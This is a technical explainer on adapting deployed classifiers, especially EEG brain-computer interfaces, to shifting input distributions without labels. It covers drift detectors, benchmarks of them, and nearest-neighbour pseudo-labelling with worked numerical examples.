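# Adapting deployed classifiers to changing inputs without labels, by relabelling new data and adding ensemble members

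## Classifying a changing stream when no labels arrive

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Engineers usually build one by fitting a model to source data, which are examples whose correct classes, or labels, they already have. After deployment, the classifier receives unlabelled inputs, which may stop resembling the source data over time. Engineers can leave the classifier unchanged, as a frozen model, or adapt it, which means changing it during use with the unlabelled inputs as the only new evidence.

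### A brain-computer interface on Monday and Thursday

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a device. One common design records an electroencephalogram (EEG), the faint voltages that electrodes pick up on the scalp, while the user imagines moving the left or right hand. A classifier then decides which hand it was. In a calibration session, an arrow on a screen points left or right and the user imagines the matching movement, so the arrow's direction provides the label. When the user operates the device days later, there is no arrow, and the system has no record of which hand the user meant. Asking the user is unlikely to help, since the people who most need such an interface may have no other quick way to answer. Specialists use the term extreme verification latency for situations like this, where no true labels arrive after an initial labelled set.

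Meanwhile the EEG signals have changed. Saha and Baumert (2020), in *Intra- and Inter-subject Variability in EEG-Based Sensorimotor Brain Computer Interface*, trace the variation to fatigue, attention and memory load, among other things. Raza, Rathee and colleagues (2018), in *Covariate Shift Estimation based Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Handling Non-Stationarity*, add electrode placement. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A large EEG dataset for studying cross-session variability in motor imagery*, recorded 25 people in five sessions, two or three days apart, with about 100 imagined grasps in each. When training and test trials came from the same session, the best of five methods averaged 68.8% accuracy. Training on the first session and testing on the other four lowered accuracy to 53.7%, which the team could not statistically distinguish from guessing. Accuracy varied a good deal between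 people, and one participant's third session still reached 90%.

Ma and colleagues also report a figure of 78.9% after "adaptation", but they trained a network on other participants and then retrained it on labelled trials from the person being tested. The figure therefore measures performance with new labels and doesn't apply when none arrive.

The drop also occurs outside imagined movement. *A Cross-Session Dataset for Collaborative Brain-Computer Interfaces* covers an interface that picks out target pictures from a rapid sequence. The chance that its classifier scores a random target above a random non-target fell from 0.90 within a day to 0.67 across days.

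### Kinds of shift

Let p(x, y) be the joint probability of input x and label y, and let "old" mean at training time and "new" mean at time of use.

- *Concept drift* is any change over time in this joint distribution: p_old(x, y) ≠ p_new(x, y). A spam filter faces it whenever spammers change their wording or simply send more.
- *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs alone: p_old(x) ≠ p_new(x), while p_old(y | x) = p_new(y | x). A driving system that learned in clear weather and now meets fog is the example in Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*. The pictures look different, but the classes and their meaning are the same.
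- *Label shift* is a change in how common the classes are: p_old(y) ≠ p_new(y), while p_old(x | y) = p_new(x | y). A diagnostic model that learned from equal numbers of healthy and diseased people meets it in a region where the disease is widespread.

Concept drift includes covariate shift, which is a change in the input distribution p(x). Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, use the name "real drift" for a change in p(y | x), the relation between inputs and labels. Maharana and colleagues give the example of road-surface features that indicate "safe" on a dry day and "unsafe" on a wet one. Detecting a change in p(y | x) typically requires labels, whereas a change in p(x) shows up in the inputs.

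Label shift usually changes p(y | x) too. Suppose a test reading is twice as common among diseased people as among healthy ones. If half the population is diseased, a person with that reading has the disease with probability 2/3. If 80% are diseased, the probability is 8/9, even though the disease produces the same readings.

### Why a shift in the inputs alone does damage

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but each input's correct label stays the same. A classifier can still become less accurate, because most learned rules are reliable only on inputs like those in the training data.

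*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a simple example, shown here with its free parameter set to 0.05. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The correct label is 0 for inputs between 0.85 and 0.95, and 1 everywhere else. The classifier must output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. If the source inputs are spread evenly over the whole range, the best cut-off is 0.85, which misclassifies only the inputs between 0.95 and 1, an error of 5%. If all new inputs then fall between 0.95 and 1, the error rises to 100%, even though the correct label for each input has not changed. A cut-off at 1 would classify all the new inputs correctly, but its error on the source inputs is 10%, so training would not select it.

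Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and labels. Covariate shift matters for fitting parameters only when the model is misspecified, according to *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008). The classical remedy, from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, multiplies each source example's term in the training objective by w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x), so that the fit concentrates where the new inputs fall. In the threshold example, the weights remove every source example below 0.95, and training then sets the cut-off at 1.

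A more flexible model avoids this problem and runs into another one. A small sample pins it down only near the examples it contains, and elsewhere the fitted rule depends heavily on which examples happened to be drawn. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, make the dependence exact for parametric models that can express the truth. With enough source data, the excess loss on new inputs is at most of the order of

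Tr(I_new · I_old⁻¹) / n,

up to a logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of source examples, and the matrices I_new and I_old measure how much the new and old inputs reveal about the model's parameters. The trace is large when the new inputs depend on parameters that the old ones barely constrained. Ge and colleagues also proved that in this setting no method improves on ordinary training with source data by more than a constant factor.

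A classifier that gives the correct p(y | x) for every x needs no adaptation to covariate shift, because a change in p(x) only changes how often each of its correct outputs comes up. Its accuracy may still fall if the new inputs are more ambiguous, but no update could recover that loss. Adaptation can therefore only help imperfect classifiers, and the most it can do is remove their avoidable errors on the new inputs. Ge and colleagues think that large modern models come close to the well-specified case. A brain-computer interface with a hundred training trials is probably far from it.

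All this holds only if the shift is covariate shift. Raza and colleagues assume that it is for EEG, and illustrate the assumption with a plot of one person's training and test features, each with its own dividing line. With enough data, the two lines would match if p(y | x) had stayed fixed and a straight line were the right shape. Different lines can mean that the shape is wrong, that the samples were too small to place the line accurately, or that p(y | x) changed too, and the plot cannot distinguish these explanations.

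### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

In the threshold example, the new inputs between 0.95 and 1 could still have label 1, or their labels could have flipped to 0. The source data and the new inputs are the same in both cases, so more unlabelled data would not help to tell which case holds. If the labels are still 1, reweighting the source data reduces the error from 100% to zero. If they have flipped, the frozen model with its cut-off at 0.85 happens to be entirely right, and reweighting raises the error from zero to 100%.

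The second world violates covariate shift, but adaptation without labels can also fail when covariate shift holds. Ben-David and colleagues show this with another pair of worlds. In both, the source inputs lie at the odd multiples of a tiny step and all have label 0, while the new inputs lie at the even multiples. The new inputs all have label 1 in one world and label 0 in the other. No input occurs in both sets, so no input changes its label, and covariate shift holds in both worlds. Any classifier's error rates on the new inputs in the two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one world at least half its outputs are wrong. They use constructions of this kind to prove theorems that cover every possible algorithm without labels from the new distribution.

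The odd and even points are artificial, but real data poses the same difficulty. An EEG recording almost never repeats exactly, so assuming that the same input keeps the same label puts almost no constraint on the labels of new recordings. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) similarly points out that where new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones, the old p(y | x) has no unique value, so a shift in it is not well defined.

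Without labels, an engineer also cannot tell from the stream alone whether an adapted classifier beats the frozen one. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that the old data and the new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if assumptions about the shift single out one p_new(y | x). In their example, the inputs come from two overlapping bell curves, one per class, and the new stream contains more from one curve than before. Covariate shift and label shift both fit the old data and the new inputs, but they imply different error rates for the same classifier.

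### Assumptions that make adaptation possible

Some assumptions do give guarantees. For any classifier h in the class under consideration, Ben-David and colleagues cite the bound

|Err_new(h) − Err_old(h)| ≤ λ + d.

d measures how far apart the old and new input distributions are, over the regions on which two classifiers in the class could disagree. λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the class achieves on the old and new data. If both are small, a classifier trained on the old data also works on the new data. The impossibility theorems show that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the assumption is redundant once both conditions hold. However, this guarantee applies to the frozen model and gives no reason to adapt it.

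Justifying adaptation without labels requires assumptions about how labels relate to inputs. Raza and colleagues assume smoothness, meaning that inputs close to each other tend to share a label. This rules out the odd-and-even world, in which very close neighbours have opposite labels, but not the other world. A related assumption is that the classes form clusters separated by sparse regions, so unlabelled inputs show where a boundary could plausibly lie.

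Many methods also need change to be gradual, in the everyday sense of small steps. Suppose left-hand trials centre on −1 along some feature and right-hand trials on +1, and then both move up by 2. If they jump, the left-hand trials land where the right-hand ones used to be, and a comparison with Monday's data mislabels them all. If they move in eight steps of 0.25, each new left-hand group lies 0.25 from the previous left-hand group and 1.75 from the previous right-hand one, so a comparison with recent examples can still label it correctly. The oldest examples must drop out of the comparison, because Monday's right-hand trials still sit at +1. This movement is real drift, not covariate shift, so a method that assumes covariate shift can sometimes work even when that assumption fails, provided the change is gradual.

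An engineer can test smoothness on Monday's labelled trials but has to assume that it still holds on Thursday. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that, even under very strong assumptions, the necessary sample can grow without bound as the set of possible inputs grows. It also describes settings in which most of that sample can be unlabelled, so unlabelled data provably help there.

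### From assumptions to a procedure

Self-training is the most direct way to act on such assumptions. A classifier labels new inputs, then retrains on these pseudo-labels as if they were correct. Nothing external checks the labels, so errors can cause further errors. In the worst case, the model collapses and predicts only a few classes.

Transduction labels particular inputs from stored examples, without first fitting a general rule. For example, a transductive method could label Thursday's tenth trial by finding the stored recordings that most resemble it and copying their label. The usual approach, induction, would fit a dividing line on Monday and apply it on Thursday.

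An ensemble is a set of classifiers whose outputs are combined into one prediction, often by vote. Ensembles are useful for a changing stream because new classifiers can be added without overwriting the old ones.

Passive adaptation updates the classifier continuously or on a fixed schedule, while active adaptation updates it only after a test has detected a change. In Raza and colleagues' experiments, the passive versions updated after every ten trials and the active versions after each confirmed shift. A passive system adds new pseudo-labels even when nothing has changed, whereas an active one depends on a detector that may miss a change or raise a false alarm. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the inputs it has to classify. In the continual form that Maharana and colleagues survey, it is usually passive, with the network changing after every batch.

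Raza and colleagues put the active version together as a loop of four steps.

1. Detect: a statistical test monitors the incoming inputs for a change in p(x).
2. Relabel: after a confirmed change, the system compares the unlabelled inputs received so far with their nearest labelled neighbours. It gives each input the label that dominates among them, and rejects those on which the neighbours are too divided.
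3. Retrain: the accepted inputs join the training data with their pseudo-labels, and the system fits a further classifier to the enlarged set.
4. Vote: the new classifier joins the ensemble, whose members jointly classify what comes next.

The next round of relabelling also takes its neighbours from the enlarged training set, so a wrong label added in one round is used to label later inputs.

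## Detecting a change in the inputs without labels

In the first step of the loop, the system tests whether the inputs have changed enough to justify an update. If the test misses a change, the ensemble stays the same. If it raises a false alarm, the system adds pseudo-labels and another classifier unnecessarily. Raza and colleagues built their test from two detectors that Raza, Prasad and Li (2014) proposed in *EWMA model based shift-detection methods for detecting covariate shifts in non-stationary environments*, where EWMA stands for exponentially weighted moving average. The EEG algorithm takes its first stage from a detector for a single stream of numbers and its second from a detector for several streams at once.

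### Stage one: a moving forecast

Each EEG trial yields a list of features. Stage one reduces the list to one number, x(i), which is the trial's position along the first principal component, the direction in which the training data vary most. It then forecasts each number from the earlier ones and issues a warning when the forecast is too far off. The forecast comes from the moving average

z(i) = λx(i) + (1 − λ)z(i−1),

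where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old values fade. With λ = 0.5 the latest value has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The forecast for x(i) is the average just before it arrives, so the prediction error is

err(i) = x(i) − z(i−1).

Stage one also keeps a running estimate of the error's variance, with a second smoothing constant ϑ:

σ²(i) = ϑ·err(i)² + (1 − ϑ)σ²(i−1).

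A warning follows whenever x(i) falls outside the band

z(i−1) ± L·σ(i−1).

A larger L gives fewer warnings. The starting value z(0) is the mean of the training data, σ²(0) is the mean squared prediction error on those data, and λ is the value that minimises that error. This kind of forecast is optimal for a series in which each value equals the previous value plus a new random shock minus a fixed fraction of the previous shock. For other series it is a convenient approximation.

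The listing in the 2018 preprint has x(i) + z(i−1) for the error where these formulas have x(i) − z(i−1), and it doesn't square the error in the variance. Both are almost certainly misprints, since the published 2014 paper has the minus sign and the square. If someone copied the listing literally, a steady stream at 10 would give an "error" of 20 every time, and the band would widen until almost nothing fell outside it.

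Here is a short stream with λ = 0.5, ϑ = 0.1 and L = 3, starting from a mean of 10 and an error standard deviation of 0.2.

| Step | Value x(i) | Forecast z(i−1) | Band | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 9.4 to 10.6 | 0.2 | inside |
| 2 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.5 to 10.7 | −0.2 | inside |
| 3 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 9.4 to 10.6 | 0.2 | inside |
| 4 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 9.5 to 10.7 | 1.0 | warning |
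| 5 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 9.5 to 11.7 | 0.5 | inside |

The fifth value is as high as the fourth but causes no warning, because the large error at step 4 has already raised the forecast to 10.6 and the standard deviation to 0.37. A lasting jump therefore tends to produce only one warning. If the second stage wrongly rejects that warning, there may not be another.

Slow change is a bigger problem. Suppose the values rise by 0.1 at every step. The forecast then trails them by 0.1/λ = 0.2, which is well inside the band, and after 100 steps the stream has moved from 10 to 20 without a warning. Relabelling from recent neighbours works best when change is gradual, so the detector may fail to start the loop when relabelling would work well.

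The projection also makes the first stage miss some shifts. A shift at right angles to the first principal component leaves x(i) unchanged, and the second stage, which examines all the features, runs only after a warning. The direction of greatest variance may not be the one that separates left-hand from right-hand trials.

### Stage two: a check on the warning

The second stage is Hotelling's T-squared test, which compares the means of two groups of measurements over several features at once:

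T² = (m₁ − m₂)ᵀ (S₁/n₁ + S₂/n₂)⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the groups' mean vectors, S₁ and S₂ their covariance matrices, and n₁ and n₂ their sizes. With a single feature, T² is the squared difference between the means divided by the variance of that difference. For example, if each group has ten values with a variance of 0.1, a difference of 1 between the means gives T² = 50, and a difference of 0.1 gives T² = 0.5. The threshold at the 5% level is about 4.4, so the test would confirm a warning in the first case and reject it in the second.

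The two papers choose the groups differently. Raza, Prasad and Li wait for more observations after a warning and compare them with the same number from before it. The EEG algorithm compares a three-second window of features from the current trial with averaged features from the training data. This avoids the wait, but it tests whether the current trial differs from the training average, not whether the stream changed at the warning. A single odd trial, such as one in which the user coughed, could trigger both stages.

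In one of the 2014 experiments, the mean of a stream of 2,000 values jumped from 1 to 3. The first stage alone detected the jump immediately but also raised a few false alarms. Adding the second stage, which for single streams is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, removed the false alarms but delayed detection by ten values. In a longer stream with many jumps, the second stage again removed every false alarm but also rejected one in nine genuine shifts.

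Results on EEG were much worse. With five channels from one person, a multivariate chart on principal components missed 71% of shifts. Replacing these with independent components, which estimate statistically independent sources in the signal, reduced misses to 16%, with a false-alarm rate of 38%. The second stage reduced false alarms to 28% but raised misses to 18%. These rates are less certain than those from synthetic data because nobody knows when the distribution of an EEG recording truly changes. Raza, Prasad and Li nevertheless recommended independent components for EEG with several channels, but the later algorithm returned to principal components, with the one-variable chart.

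### What other detectors monitor

Most label-free detectors compare a reference window of older inputs with a window of recent ones. They differ in what they compute from the two windows, and therefore in which changes they detect.

The simplest method is a two-sample test, which estimates how likely two windows would be to differ at least this much if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one feature at a time and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The Hellinger distance, another common measure, compares histograms of each feature. Any sufficiently large change in a feature triggers these methods, whether or not the classifier uses that feature. Testing many features also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Feature-by-feature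 tests also miss changes in how features combine. If two features used to rise together and now move in opposite directions, each feature's distribution can stay the same while a classifier that relies on the pair fails.

D3, the Discriminative Drift Detector, gives reference inputs one artificial label and recent inputs another, then trains a classifier to tell them apart (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024, *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*). If the classifier does well on held-out inputs, the two sets must differ, and D3 signals a drift. This needs no true labels and examines all features together. However, D3 also reacts to harmless changes, because the artificial task is unrelated to the real one. For example, a new amplifier that added a constant to one unused channel would make old and new recordings easy to separate. D3 can also miss changes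 that its classifier can't detect. The original version uses a linear classifier, which can hardly separate two sets with the same mean, even if the recent inputs are far more spread out or their correlations have reversed.

The Image-Based Drift Detector, IBDD, compares the two windows entry by entry, as one might compare two pictures pixel by pixel, and takes the mean squared difference. Despite the name, it works on any numerical data. To set its limits, it shuffles the reference data repeatedly and records how much the difference varies, and it signals a drift when the recent window lies more than two standard deviations away. For independent inputs, the expected squared difference in one feature is

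(μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂²,

where μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance in each window. IBDD can therefore pick up a change in spread that a linear D3 would miss. A harmless change in an irrelevant feature raises the same sum, and a reversed correlation leaves it unchanged.

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) presents MD3, a method that monitors the share of inputs in the deployed classifier's margin, the zone near the decision boundary where it is least certain. A support vector machine separates two classes with a line or plane w·x + b = 0, and its margin contains every input with |w·x + b| ≤ 1. For classifiers without such a margin, MD3 trains an ensemble on random subsets of the features and measures the share of inputs on which its members disagree strongly. MD3 signals a possible drift when the share moves too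 far from its usual value in either direction.

They compared this measure with the Hellinger distance on small synthetic datasets, using a support vector machine. The last row comes from a dataset with three features, and the other rows come from one with two features. The Hellinger distance ranges from 0 to 1.

| Change in the inputs | Rise in error | Change in margin share | Hellinger distance |
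|---|---|---|---|
| Shift away from the boundary | 0 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Equal shift towards the boundary | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Drastic shift in all features | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.69 |
| Shift in an irrelevant feature | 0 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Hellinger distance is the same for the harmless shift away from the boundary and the harmful one towards it. The margin share distinguishes the two shifts and is unaffected by the irrelevant feature. In the third row, half of the inputs end up misclassified, but the margin share barely changes because they land far from the boundary on the wrong side. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such changes rare in practice and suggest a separate novelty detector for them. Missing these changes is serious for a system without labels, because the classifier makes these errors with high confidence.

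On six ordinary datasets, they then scrambled some of the features for one class from the midpoint onwards. When they scrambled the most informative quarter of the features, MD3 and the Hellinger method both detected the change every time. When they scrambled the least informative quarter, which hardly affected accuracy, the Hellinger method raised twelve alarms over the six datasets and MD3 raised none.

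MD3 still needs some labels. When it detects a possible drift, it requests a batch of true labels and retrains only if accuracy on that batch has fallen. A brain-computer interface in daily use could monitor for drift in the same way, but it would not have the true labels needed to confirm it.

Whatever they monitor, none of these detectors can react to a change in the labels alone.

### How well the detectors perform

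Benchmarks of label-free detectors are scarce, partly because the methods are hard to reproduce. Lukats and colleagues found 61 publications, but only ten met their criteria, which included a description precise enough to implement. They tested seven of the ten on eleven real data streams. They left out the other three because two ran too slowly and the results of one depended mostly on the random seed.

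Only one of the eleven streams had usable drift times. It contains 52,848 measurements of insects' wing beats at different temperatures, arranged so that the temperature jumps at five known points. The team scored each detector on the average time between false alarms divided by the average detection delay, multiplied by the share of drifts detected. D3 scored highest at 104.6, followed by BNDM, a Bayesian two-sample test, at 33.7. IBDD scored 7.0.

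D3 had the best score, but it missed three of the five drifts. In its best configuration, it went more than 20,000 inputs between false alarms and detected the other two drifts after about 92 inputs. BNDM found all five, after 146 inputs on average, with a false alarm about every 4,900 inputs. D3's lower false alarm rate may justify the missed drifts if each alarm starts an update on unverified pseudo-labels. BNDM is safer when a missed drift could make a wheelchair turn the wrong way for an afternoon. The scores are also optimistic, because each is the best from a search over many settings on the same stream, which nobody could do when deploying a detector.

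For the other streams, Lukats and colleagues had to judge detectors indirectly, by the accuracy of a classifier that learned from the true label after each prediction and restarted from scratch at every alarm. Detectors that raised more alarms generally gave higher accuracy, until the classifier had too little data to learn from. IBDD, which can signal again immediately after an alarm, gave the best accuracy on five of the eleven streams, more than any other detector, despite its poor score on the known drifts. One of those streams, a collection of poker hands, is mostly ordered, so consecutive inputs often belong to the same class. In another ordered stream, of outdoor objects, repeating the previous label is right about 90% of the time. A classifier that restarts so often that it has learned from only the last few inputs does well on such data, so its accuracy is not evidence that the alarms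 correspond to real changes.

Cerqueira and colleagues took a more controlled approach in their 2026 benchmark. They shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift and then introduced one change at a random point, either abruptly or gradually, and repeated this 50 times for each combination of dataset and change. There were four kinds of change:

- making one class rarer;
- relabelling one class as another;
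- reordering the features;
- discarding every input above the median of one feature.

A detection counted only if it came soon enough after the change. Each detector's settings were chosen using the six datasets it was not being tested on, to avoid tuning on the test data.

Twelve of the 14 detectors tracked a classifier's errors and so needed labels. The two that needed no labels were ABCD(X), which monitors the features, and STUDD, which monitors how closely a second model can imitate the deployed one. ABCD(X) ranked first on every dataset when the features were abruptly reordered, but its average rank was 13.1 out of 14 both when a class was relabelled and when a class became rarer. STUDD's average rank varied less, staying between 6 and 10 for the four abrupt changes.

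Cerqueira and colleagues attribute the poor ranks to the detectors' lack of access to the labels. That fully explains the ranks under relabelling, which leaves the inputs unchanged. It doesn't explain the ranks when one class becomes rarer, because removing examples of a class also makes its typical inputs rarer, and a sensitive enough test on the features could detect this. Nor does it explain why ABCD(X) ranked 12.7 when inputs were discarded, which changes only the inputs. Evidently, a detector that monitors the features can still miss a change in them, even one that removes about half the stream.

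### The Window Dilemma

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. A detector compares two finite samples, and its result depends on where one ends and the other begins. Their example is a stream whose mean climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. A split in the middle produces windows with means of about 2.5 and 7.5, neither of which describes the start or the end of the stream. After a split at step 90, the later window represents the present well, but the earlier one combines nine tenths of the drift into a single sample. Choosing the right split requires already knowing how the stream changes. A moving average avoids an explicit window, but choosing λ raises the same difficulty.

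Their second argument is that better accuracy doesn't show that a detector works. Researchers usually treat it as evidence because real streams rarely come with a record of when they drifted. But frequent retraining on recent data can improve accuracy whether or not the detector found any drift. The results from Lukats and colleagues are an example.

To test whether drift detectors are worth using, Gower-Winter and colleagues ran a range of classifiers on eleven real data streams. Some classifiers restarted whenever a detector signalled a drift, and others restarted on a fixed schedule. The detectors included D3 and IBDD, as well as two that use labels. The strongest methods were random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. One of these, the Adaptive Random Forest, has built-in drift detectors and replaces trees that perform badly. The team compared it with two ordinary batch forests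 that retrained from scratch at regular intervals, one on all the data so far and the other on only the most recent data.

At first the Adaptive Random Forest had the best median rank of all the methods, but it could learn from every new label immediately, while the two batch forests had to wait for 50 to 5,000 labels, depending on the stream. Once it had to wait for the same number of labels, at least one of the two beat it on each of the eleven streams. The forest that kept all the data beat it on eight streams, and only the forest that kept recent data beat it on the other three, so an engineer would have to know in advance which kind of stream to expect. The matched schedule also removes the adaptive forest's main advantage, its ability to respond at once.

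All these classifiers received the correct label after each prediction, so the study provides evidence about the value of drift detectors but little evidence about adaptation without labels. Keeping all past data and retraining often is a good policy when the data carry true labels, because each round adds correct information, but with pseudo-labels each round may add errors.

### Reasons to detect first

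That difference is one reason to use a detector. An unnecessary update with true labels mostly wastes computation, but one with pseudo-labels also risks training the classifier on wrong labels. A test that prevents some of these updates can therefore be useful even if it often errs. No benchmark described here measures this benefit directly, because all of them retrain on correct labels.

Even with labels, detectors did reasonably well on simpler classifiers in the experiments of Gower-Winter and colleagues. One version of D3 used a decision tree instead of a linear model to tell old inputs from new. When the classifier was a single decision tree that learns incrementally, this version had a median rank of 9, against 13 both for restarting on a schedule and for never restarting. The team does not dismiss detection, but would like detectors to report where and how a stream is changing, instead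 of only that it has changed.

The other common argument for updating only after a detected shift is that it saves computation. In one of their EEG datasets, Raza and colleagues confirmed an average of between five and six shifts per person over the 144 test trials, whereas updating after every ten trials would have meant 14 updates. EmbodiTTA (2025) likewise updates the model only on demand during test-time adaptation. Either approach saves computation only if the detector uses less than the updates it prevents. The one-variable, two-stage test from 2014 processed its 2,000-value stream in a quarter of a second, but the version with independent components needed more than 16 seconds for the five-channel EEG data. According to *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023), developers have concentrated on how accurately their detectors find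 drift and seldom benchmark running time.

People can also use an alarm to decide when to step in. On four security datasets, such as spam and phishing pages, Sethi and Kantardzic requested labels for only 5% to 19% of the stream, and average accuracy stayed within about 1.3 percentage points of a system that checked every label. An unchanged classifier was 6 to 33 points less accurate than that system. A brain-computer interface could similarly offer the user a short calibration session after an alarm. Detectors can also act as a safeguard after adaptation has begun, if they monitor the adapting model's estimated error instead of its inputs.

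## Labelling new inputs from their nearest neighbours

After a confirmed change, the system has a set of unlabelled inputs and a pool of labelled ones, and must decide which labels to copy to the new inputs. Raza and colleagues use transduction, an idea that goes back to Vladimir Vapnik, who advised against solving a more general problem as a step towards solving a particular one. Someone who needs labels for twenty trials doesn't need a rule for every possible trial, and a small data set may support those labels better than it supports a general rule.

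In Vapnik's version, the new inputs help to determine one another's labels. For example, a transductive support vector machine looks for the labelling of the new inputs that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Nearest-neighbour labelling is a looser case of transduction. It labels each new input separately, and because it can label any input, it is in effect an unstated general rule. Each label depends only on nearby examples, whereas the transductive support vector machine fits one boundary to all the data.

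### Deriving the weighted vote

To label an input x, draw a sphere around it and enlarge the sphere until it contains K labelled points. Let V be its volume, N the number of labelled points in the whole pool, N_A the number of those with label A, and K_A the number with label A inside the sphere. Three estimates follow from counting:

- the density of inputs near x is P(x) = K / (N·V);
- the density of class A near x is P(x | A) = K_A / (N_A·V);
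- the overall probability of class A is P(A) = N_A / N.

Bayes' theorem combines them:

P(A | x) = P(x | A)·P(A) / P(x) = K_A / K.

Everything else cancels, so the estimated probability of a class is its share of the neighbours. If seven of the ten nearest trials are left-hand trials, the estimate for "left" is 0.7.

A plain count gives a neighbour at the edge of the sphere as much influence as one right next to x. Raza and colleagues therefore weight each neighbour by its distance d from x:

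w(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²).

The free parameter σ sets how quickly a neighbour's weight falls with distance. The weight is 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. Each class's share is now the sum of its neighbours' weights divided by the sum of all K weights. The larger share is the confidence ratio, and the system keeps the label only if this ratio exceeds a threshold Γ.

### Confidence far from the labelled data

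Suppose σ = 1 and the three nearest labelled points lie at distances 1, 1 and 2, with labels A, A and B. Their weights are 0.607, 0.607 and 0.135, so the confidence ratio for A is 1.213 / 1.348, or about 0.90. If the input moves away until the distances are 5, 5 and 6, the weights shrink to roughly 0.0000037, 0.0000037 and 0.000000015. The ratio rises to about 0.998, even though the input now resembles the labelled points much less.

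This happens because the ratio depends on differences between squared distances. One A neighbour outweighs the B neighbour by a factor of

exp((d_B² − d_A²) / 2σ²).

B is one unit further away than A in both cases, but the difference in squared distance is 4 − 1 = 3 in the first and 36 − 25 = 11 in the second. For any two fixed points, this difference changes linearly as the input moves in a straight line. The odds therefore change exponentially, unless the input moves at right angles to the line joining the two points. When the input is far enough from both points, the nearest neighbour alone usually determines the label, with a ratio close to 1.

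Shifted inputs often lie far from the labelled data, so the confidence ratio is least reliable for the inputs where it is most needed. A stricter threshold makes this problem worse. With Γ = 0.95, the system would reject the input whose nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 1 and 2 and accept the one whose neighbours are at 5, 5 and 6.

When the neighbours are far away, V is large and P(x) is small, but P(x) cancels in the last step of the derivation. An engineer can restore this information by also requiring the total weight to exceed some minimum. In the example, the total weight falls from 1.35 for the nearby input to 0.0000075 for the distant one. Alternatively, the engineer can add a small constant to each class's sum before dividing. With a constant of 0.05, the ratio is 0.87 for the nearby input and 0.50 for the distant one, so any reasonable Γ rejects the distant one.

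The simplest remedy is an absolute distance limit. *An Evolving Population Approach to Data-Stream Classification with Extreme Verification Latency* (Fahy and Yang, 2023) uses small spherical classifiers, each with a fixed radius and one class label. An input inside one or more spheres takes the label of the nearest centre. An input outside all of them counts as "unrecognised" and may be noise, an outlier or a sign of change. If the application needs a label for every input, the system can use the label of the most similar sphere.

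A tight distance limit rejects the shifted inputs that made the update necessary. A limit works best when change is gradual, because inputs just beyond the old data fall within it and join the pool, which brings the next inputs within the limit too. After an abrupt jump, the system rejects everything and learns nothing, but this is at least safer than adding confident labels with little basis.

### How the settings affect the labels

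**The width σ.** The same neighbours can produce very different ratios:

| σ | Distances 1, 1, 2 | Distances 5, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Unweighted vote | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A threshold of 0.8 would accept both inputs at σ = 1 and reject both at σ = 3. Γ is therefore meaningful only for a fixed σ, and a ratio of 0.9 doesn't mean the label has a 90% chance of being right.

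If the number of neighbours, K, is small, a few odd examples can determine the label. With a large K, the sphere may reach into regions where another class dominates, although the weights reduce the damage if σ is small. *AdaNPC* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best K was around 10 for 60,000 images of rotated digits and around 50 for 9,991 pictures in several artistic styles. The paper links the smaller set's need for more neighbours to the greater differences between its styles.

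**The threshold Γ.** With two classes, the larger share is never below 0.5, so only values of Γ from 0.5 upwards matter. Raising Γ gives fewer labels and, close to the labelled data, usually more accurate ones. But the inputs that still get labels tend to lie deep inside a class, where the old classifier already works. Raising Γ first excludes inputs near the boundary, which carry more information about where the boundary should now lie.

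Raza and colleagues chose K and Γ separately for each person by trying combinations on 30% of the training trials and keeping the most accurate one. In one of their two datasets, all of these trials came from a single session, so they chose the settings using inputs that had not yet shifted between sessions. The best settings after a shift may be different.

Some methods replace the cut-off with a weight. Litrico, Del Bue and Morerio (2023), in *Guiding Pseudo-labels with Uncertainty Estimation for Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, average the neighbours' predicted probabilities and compute the entropy H of the average, scaled to run from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even split. The pseudo-label counts in training with weight exp(−H). For two classes, average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weight of 0.63, and an even split gives 0.37. They chose this gradual decrease so that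 inputs near the boundary, whose neighbours naturally disagree, would still contribute. The weight depends only on how much the neighbours agree, so distant neighbours that agree still count in full.

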